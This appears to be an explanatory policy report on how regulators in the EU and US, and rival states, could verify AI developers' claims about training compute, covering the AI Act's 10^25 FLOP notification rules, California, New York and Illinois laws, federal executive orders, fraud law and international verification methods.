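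The Commission expects a developer to estimate its compute use before the large pre-training run begins, because by then the developer has planned the run and set aside the chips. The developer may choose its own method within the 30% margin, but it has to document its assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

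Rounding to two significant figures can hide whether a total is above the threshold. For example, a developer would report 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it, as 1.0 × 10^25.

### A developer just below the threshold

Suppose a developer called Alder plans a model and estimates that training will take 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. With a 30% margin of error, the true total could be from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. If every total in that range were equally likely, the chance of crossing the 10^25 threshold would be about 31%.

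The European Commission's guidelines are not entirely clear about whether Alder has to notify yet. They tell a developer whose estimate is below the threshold to monitor its actual and expected compute closely. But they also say that a developer may have to notify during training if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, and they don't specify how likely is enough. Alder probably doesn't have to notify yet, because the first rule fits its case more exactly.

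The margin allows for imprecise estimates, but it does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, because the presumption applies to the compute that training actually took. As the run goes on, Alder can replace its forecasts with records, so an error of 30% becomes harder to excuse.

| Date | What Alder does | Expected total (10^25 FLOP) | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Completes its plan for pre-training | 0.90 | Monitor compute |
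| 10 May | Decides to generate private synthetic data | 0.96 | Keep monitoring |
| 3 June | Approves a longer reinforcement learning phase | 1.08 | Notify by 17 June |

Alder would report 1.1 × 10^25. If it didn't and the Commission found out, the Commission could designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine Alder for failing to notify. The extra duties would still date from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so staying silent would not postpone them. However, the Commission would first have to establish, without a filing from Alder, that the model had crossed the threshold.

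### Contesting the presumption

Alder can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Article 52 requires the Commission to reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated.

The main evidence is benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The European Commission also strongly advises developers to supply the model's architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples and training methods. The arguments can overturn the presumption only if they "manifestly" call it into question.

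Alder has a reasonable case. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Alder's total is only 8% above the threshold, and in 2024 Llama 3.1 405B already used more than three times as much compute. Alder could not succeed by promising good safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as a reason to classify the model differently.

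The extra duties still apply while a developer contests the presumption, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A developer that wins may therefore have already done much of the work it hoped to avoid. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send Alder a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file, except for other parties' secrets. The final decision must include reasons.

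If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when Alder receives the decision. Alder must notify again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

This part of the procedure tests how capable the model is, not whether the compute figure is right. Developers' submissions could still help the Commission check the figure if they include the number of parameters (P) and the amount of training data (D), the two inputs to the 6 × P × D formula. But the Commission only advises developers to include these numbers, and only developers that contest the presumption have a reason to do so.

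### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. The Commission has to justify such a designation, and the developer's extra duties begin only when the developer learns of the decision. If Alder had stayed at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP but built an unusually capable model, the Commission could still have designated the model.

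Six months after the designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment. Article 52 requires the developer to give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission has to consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

A provider can request reassessment only for a model that the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria. If the Commission had rejected Alder's arguments against the presumption, Alder could not request reassessment. Its formal remedy would be to ask an EU court to annul the rejection under the general rules on challenging Commission decisions.

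A model near 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the leading models every year. Under Article 52, this kind of new fact is a reason to reassess a designation, but a developer whose model entered the class through the presumption has no equivalent right to raise it later.

### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission's one-third rule determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. If the company doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, the rule uses a fixed limit. That limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at roughly 10^23 FLOP.

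The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, six times as much as a company that doesn't. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the figure, although the guidelines don't require the original developer to answer.

If a company passes the limit with a model that has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties itself.

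The one-third rule can also let a model cross 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to notify. Suppose Alder had released its model at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and another company had trained it further with 0.25 × 10^25, for a total of 1.15 × 10^25. The second company would normally not count as a provider, because it used only 28% as much compute as Alder, and Alder would not have to count the second company's compute. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could decide differently in a particular case.

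### Alerts, requests and evaluations

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission. In the 2024 wording that RGPD's *Article 90* reproduces, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must give reasons but doesn't need proof, so it could send an alert if outside estimates suggested that an undeclared model had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission may then use its investigative powers but doesn't have to.

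Article 91 lets the Commission demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The panel can ask the Commission to make such a request. A lawyer may answer for the developer, but the developer remains fully responsible for what the lawyer supplies.

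If this information isn't enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the board of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets outside software query it) or by other technical means, including source code.

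The next step is corrective measures. RGPD's *Article 93* lists three, again in the 2024 wording. The Commission can request that a developer meet its obligations under Articles 53 and 54, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The first measure doesn't mention Article 52, so it doesn't expressly cover a missing notification, for which designation and a fine are the more obvious responses.

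Article 94 takes its procedural rights from the EU's general rules on product inspections, as Springlex's *Article 94* (2024) shows. The Commission must hear from a company before taking a measure, except in an emergency, according to JD Supra's legal summary, *The EU AI Act*.

### Fines and court review

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do so if the developer breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information, answers one falsely or incompletely, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a corrective measure. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. If Alder's turnover were €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so its maximum would be €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

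The Commission bears the burden of proof here and must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose Alder had never extended its training and had honestly estimated 0.9 × 10^25, but actually used 1.1 × 10^25. The estimate would have been within the permitted margin, but the Commission could still ask why Alder had not noticed the overrun during training. Alder's best defence would be its record of its assumptions and how it checked them during the run.

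Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. If the developer challenges the fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it, which is an unusually broad power for a court.

Articles 92 and 101 also require the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. These rules cover how the Commission selects independent experts and what safeguards a company has during a case. In July 2025 the Commission wrote in its guidelines that more detailed acts would follow. It didn't mention these acts when it later explained what would change once its powers took effect.

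### Practice since August 2026

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could rule on classification from the same day. It could not demand information or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

In the meantime, the Commission depended on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in May 2026, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to an agreement on access to its Mythos model.

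The Commission did not plan to change its approach much in August. In *The Commission's enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. It also says the AI Office had been receiving information from developers since the previous year, but doesn't say how many notifications it had received.

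The European Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their data or taken part in the dialogues.

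Sources disagree about the number of recipients. Mondaq gives more than 30 companies for the copyright group alone. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, put that group at about 20, with about ten more in the safety group, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures are more likely to be right, because together they roughly match the total of more than 30 in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission had earlier declined to name the recipients, but she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

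By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. None of these accounts gives the text of the questions or answers, and none mentions a question about training compute, a notification, a developer contesting the presumption, a designation or a fine. The first known use of the powers therefore shows that the Commission will demand documents from leading developers, but not how it would handle a doubtful compute figure.

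Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It doesn't require the Commission to publish the FLOP figure, the developer's arguments or the reasons for a decision. An outsider could therefore see that a model is on the list but be unable to compare its developer's filing with an independent estimate such as Epoch AI's.

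### Can the Commission check the figure?

For now, the Commission has to rely mainly on documents. Article 91 lets it demand any information necessary to assess compliance, which could include job logs, chip counts, electricity records and the developer's own copies of its cloud bills. The Commission could use these to compare the model and hardware counts, which should catch honest errors but not consistently falsified records.

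Article 91 lets the Commission demand records from the developer, but not from the cloud company, the chip maker or the electricity supplier. Those companies are best placed to contradict the developer, so their evidence would make falsified developer records easier to expose.

Evaluating the model doesn't verify the reported compute either. Source code and the model's files could confirm how many parameters it has, but querying it through an API would not show how many tokens it was trained on or how many chips the developer used. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it. These will help it judge what a model can do, which matters more for safety, but they won't measure the model's training compute.

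Article 92 gives the Commission no express right to enter a data centre or attach a meter to a power cable. The AI Office can inspect sites when it supervises certain AI systems, such as a product that a company builds on its own model, according to JD Supra. That power is for checking whether the system complies, so using it to audit a past training run would be hard to justify.

The weakness matters less under the AI Act than it would under a limit on training compute. Crossing 10^25 FLOP brings extra duties but doesn't make training illegal, and a company whose model is many times over the threshold gains nothing by disputing the exact total. If the Commission doubts a figure just below the threshold, it can designate the model based on its capabilities instead. A regulator enforcing a cap would not have that option, and companies would have much more to gain from giving it a false figure.

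The procedure may also miss models that never reach the market. Article 2 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as a release only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that trained a model solely to speed up its own AI research, a use that particularly worries supporters of pacing, might therefore never have to report the compute.

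## How do United States laws treat compute claims?

A developer whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold has to file a figure with the European Commission. California also has a compute threshold, but developers there decide for themselves whether they have crossed it and don't have to send the figure to anyone. Most other American instruments deal with safety practices, and no state law in the table appears to require a company to disclose how it divides its compute. The last two rows are general laws that apply to companies of every kind.

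| Instrument | Must a developer state its compute? | Who checks | Evidence they can demand | If a statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Yes, for large clusters | Commerce Department | Reports on training, clusters and safety tests | Possible crime |
| California SB 53 (2026) | No | Attorney general | No special powers; ordinary investigation | Up to $1 million, if it concerns catastrophic risk or the safety framework |
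| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028–2029) | No | Private auditors | Whatever the company agrees to show | Auditor can lose its status for its own false report |
| New York RAISE Act (2027) | Apparently not | Attorney general | No outside audit | Attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 (2027, audits from 2028) | Apparently not | Yearly outside auditor; attorney general | What a safety audit needs | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
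| Executive Order 14409 framework (2026) | Unknown | National Security Agency and others | Voluntary access to models | Possible crime |
| White House accord (2026) | No reported duty | External auditor | Whatever the company agrees to show | No penalty of its own |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | No | Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |
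| Securities law | No general duty | Securities and Exchange Commission; investors in court | Documents and testimony | Fines, damages or prison |

### The reporting duty that ended in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest to a federal requirement that companies state their compute. It made reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training or planning a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training activities, security measures and safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

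Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster, whatever they used it for. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify a number format, so this threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak or half as many at their 8-bit peak.

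The order required claims about inventory and location, but not about allocation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the same threshold. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The law doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs. A developer near the threshold could therefore leave out the compute used to generate its private synthetic data, conclude that SB 53 didn't apply, and file nothing that anyone could question.

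Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved, but none of the required items is a compute figure.

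Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This requirement covers models that never reach the market, which the EU procedure may miss. But the summaries are about catastrophic risk rather than compute, and the public has no right to request them.

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their safety framework, the document in which they must explain how they handle these risks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that falsely said its model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would probably not break the ban, because a compute figure alone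 concerns neither catastrophic risk nor compliance with the framework.

A company could bring compute under the ban by writing it into its framework. Suppose the framework promises new safety tests whenever training compute rises fourfold. If compute actually rose fivefold and the company reported a threefold rise to avoid the tests, it would arguably have made a false statement about its compliance. Dean and Larsen's idea of putting compute allocation reports in the framework relies on the same reasoning. But the company can rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

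Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, that is about 0.003% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. The penalty section also applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the ban but face no penalty under that section.

SB 53 doesn't require audits or give officials a right to collect job logs. A developer that blacks out parts of a published document must keep the full version for five years, so the attorney general could seek it through an ordinary investigation or lawsuit.

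California's legislature seems to have noticed that outsiders can't check who is covered. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. One of its aims must be a definition that parties "other than the frontier developer" can verify, which is hard to do with a threshold in operations. But the department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and a compute threshold helps with that.

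### Who audits, and what?

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free from its clients' control. Clients may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*.

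No company has to hire one of these auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 813* reproduces, offered companies more legal protection. One would have made certification a defence against liability, and a later one would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Removing these protections gave companies less reason to volunteer, but it also limited the harm a careless audit could do.

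The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, an unregistered auditor may not sell or carry out a "covered" audit. Registered auditors must give the client a signed report and must refuse work where a financial or other interest would impair their independence. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*.

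SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of a purely voluntary compute report would probably fall outside that definition. If the company had made the report part of its SB 53 framework, the audit would probably qualify.

Unlike SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort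 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois audit covers safety practices. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the contents of the transparency report, which closely follow California's and don't seem to include compute. If a company's framework uses compute to decide when to run tests, an auditor might still need job logs to check whether the company ran them on time. That check wouldn't show what share of the company's compute went to safety.

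Illinois audits begin on the day of California's deadline for publishing its criteria, a year before California has to open its register. The first auditors may therefore have few official standards to work from.

New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the attorney general can enforce the law in each of the three states, and private citizens can't sue under it. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere.

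### A federal review with unpublished rules

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, selects models by their capabilities rather than by how much compute they took. Federal agencies design a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part may have to allow for up to 30 days of government access before release, according to Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

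Taking part is voluntary. The order prohibits reading it as authorising compulsory licences or approval before release, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains. But companies can still find a voluntary review hard to refuse, especially if they want government contracts.

The administration finished the framework for these reviews by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders also can't tell whether it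 includes a request for compute figures.

Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order doesn't give Congress an unclassified summary or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Researchers and smaller companies can't find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. She also worries that an intelligence agency will help decide which outside organisations get early access to the most capable models.

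Hickok's explanation for the secrecy, which is not an official statement, is that an adversary who knew the test could work out which attacks the government can detect. Her explanation is a good reason to keep the test secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the procedure, such as who reviews a model, how long they have and whether the developer can contest the result.

The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington at the start of September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), published on the group's website, describes the suit as an attempt to enforce a request for information about the framework. The complaint calls the framework part of a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump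 admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a more serious allegation, that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption. The suit seeks documents, so winning it would not prove that allegation or end the reviews.

Hickok assumes that freedom of information requests can't be used to get the test or its results. That is probably right for anything the government has properly classified. But agencies normally have to release the parts of a record that they can separate from the secret parts, so a court could let the government keep the test secret and still order it to publish the procedure.

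### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It gives the auditor no legal right to a company's records and sets no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate.

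An auditor could examine compute if the company agreed, although the accord's reported terms don't require it. The accord could still matter in court, because a company that tells customers or investors it is complying has made a statement of fact, which is subject to general laws against deception.

### Deceptive claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. Under settled law, the FTC has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

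It is less clear which compute claims matter to customers. If a company advertises that its new model took ten times as much compute as the old one, it presumably expects the figure to help sales. It would be harder to show that OpenAI's 20% pledge influenced anyone's decision to pay for ChatGPT. OpenAI could also argue that a promise about the future isn't false just because the company later breaks it. The FTC could cite its long record of treating broken privacy promises as deceptive, but those promises concern customers' own data.

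The FTC has challenged an inflated claim about an AI system's training data. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of falsely claiming to have trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. IntelliVision settled. The same argument would work against an advertisement that exaggerated training compute.

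For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order restricting what the company may claim. The company is fined only if it breaks that order, so the threat of FTC action only weakly deters a single false compute claim.

### False claims to investors and officials

Securities fraud carries heavier penalties, including prison. It covers false statements made knowingly or recklessly in connection with buying or selling securities, if they would matter to a reasonable investor. The law also protects investors in private companies. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $40 million. The prosecutors alleged that he told investors AI completed the purchases, when call-centre workers completed nearly all of them.

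The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also acted against smaller exaggerations. In 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI. Like the Nate case, these cases concerned whether a company used AI as it said, not how much compute it had.

A stricter rule makes companies that sell shares to the public liable to buyers for a material false statement in their registration documents, even if the company didn't know it was false. The statutory protection for forecasts doesn't apply to a company's first public share sale. A misstatement of computing costs in a prospectus such as Anthropic's would very likely be material, because compute is one of an AI developer's largest expenses. A wrong figure for the share of compute used for safety would be less clearly material, since many investors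 might not care about it.

None of this requires a company to publish how it allocates its compute. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone doesn't violate the main provision against misleading statements, although a half-truth can. For example, a company that says most of its research compute goes to safety, but counts only one department's compute, could have made a misleading statement.

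Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is also a federal crime, even if the statement is voluntary. A company that gave false compute figures in a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could therefore be prosecuted. The law covers fewer statements to Congress, mainly those made in official inquiries such as committee investigations. The senators who asked OpenAI about its pledge appear to have written as individual members, so a false answer to them would probably not have been a crime under this law.

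### Which employees are protected?

SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

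SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules computing jobs may know far more about compute use than they do but still not qualify. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, covers all employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. The engineer's protection therefore depends partly on whether a false compute figure could break some law. That may be uncertain if the figure appears in a voluntary report.

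Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. An engineer who reported an AI company's false compute figure would have a stronger case if the figure appeared in a prospectus than in a blog post.

### Federal bills and the states

A June 2026 discussion draft sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have given auditors much stronger rights. It would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors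 would have checked compliance with safety plans, but their access to records would probably have let them see compute logs too.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Politico reported that her new version would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Auditors might well need to know how much compute the AI systems used for research. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes.

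Earlier attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state enforcement from a budget bill (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026).

In December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

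The order can't cancel a state law by itself. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no such authority. Courts sometimes find that a federal law overrides a conflicting state law even when it has no explicit provision to that effect, but the FTC's view of how far this applies to AI is not settled law. Colorado replaced its AI law before any court had ruled on challenges to it from xAI and the Justice Department.

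Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, so the next Congress will decide what happens to the FRONTIER Act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Alan Butler of EPIC and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, doubted that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, expected some progress but said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure.

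## Could rival states check each other's claims?

A regulator who doubts a company's compute figure can fine the company or take it to court. Neither China nor the United States can do that to the other, so each government would need evidence it could check for itself.

Inside one country, an auditor can compare a developer's records with those of its cloud company or electricity supplier. In a rival state, one government has power over all of them. It can order them to change their records, and it can imprison an employee who talks to foreigners. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, which gives the board members' view, not the UN's, describes a system in which developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model. Compute providers would verify the notification before supplying the chips. The brief describes this as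 technically feasible, but a rival would have little reason to trust a provider that answers to the same government as the developer.

A rival would also have little reason to trust the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that statements signed by hardware inside a hostile state's data centre are probably not enough on their own. Measurements taken from outside the chip are harder to manipulate in some ways.

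An inspector with enough access to verify a training run might also be able to steal the model, since even the weights of a large model like Llama 3.1 405B would fit on one portable drive. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance can make a state less secure.

### Six layers of verification

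Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, meeting all four of their subgoals, which include accurate declarations and the absence of hidden clusters.

| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips running undeclared code | The verifier may not trust the supplier | Some versions are common, but not secure enough |
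| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips | Needs research; some versions fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | False job records and unexplained chip use | Probably needs a separate trusted cluster | Needs research; fits existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows about | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Nearly ready |
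| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | Other states can't easily check the evidence | Already in use |

The sensor layer includes recomputation, in which secured chips rerun samples of the declared work. The sensors also help estimate whether the declared jobs account for everything the data centre did. This second step looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Kimpson, Baker and Graham later found that total power use leaves room for a lot of hidden work.

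Baker and colleagues want several layers because a trick that defeats one may not defeat another. Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. But taps and sensors may both rely on a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so sabotaging that cluster could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could both fail if only twenty people know about the violation and all of them are loyal. If each of these pairs always failed together, the six layers would amount to four independent ones, and the chance of missing the violation would rise to 0.5^4, or about 6%.

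Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each one wrongly flagged an honest state 5% of the time, at least one of the six would do so about 26% of the time. The two governments would need to agree beforehand how to treat an alarm from only one layer.

The layers based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around the technical layers until research has progressed substantially. Among other things, engineers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun, a way to predict how efficiently an honest job should run, and tamper-proof cases for the servers. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of these answers are still only proposals.

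Some of the tools could also be misused. Better lie detection would make interviews more useful, but a government could use it on its own citizens. A device that enforces rules as well as checking compliance could let whoever controls it cripple a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, vetting the taps and sensors thoroughly, and limiting verification to large-scale computing.

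### Inspectors now or a joint data centre later

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from three questions a government might want to answer: where the other side's AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a test result came from the model in question. They assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state and that leaders strongly want an agreement to work.

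Inspectors could start on the first goal immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a state could spread its training over many small sites.

The second goal is harder. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and the verifier would check it and confirm that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. Checking the register by rerunning part of the work requires computers that both states trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting how much data can enter or leave a small group of chips, for example 128. Each group could still send answers to customers, but it would not have enough capacity to exchange training updates with other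 groups.

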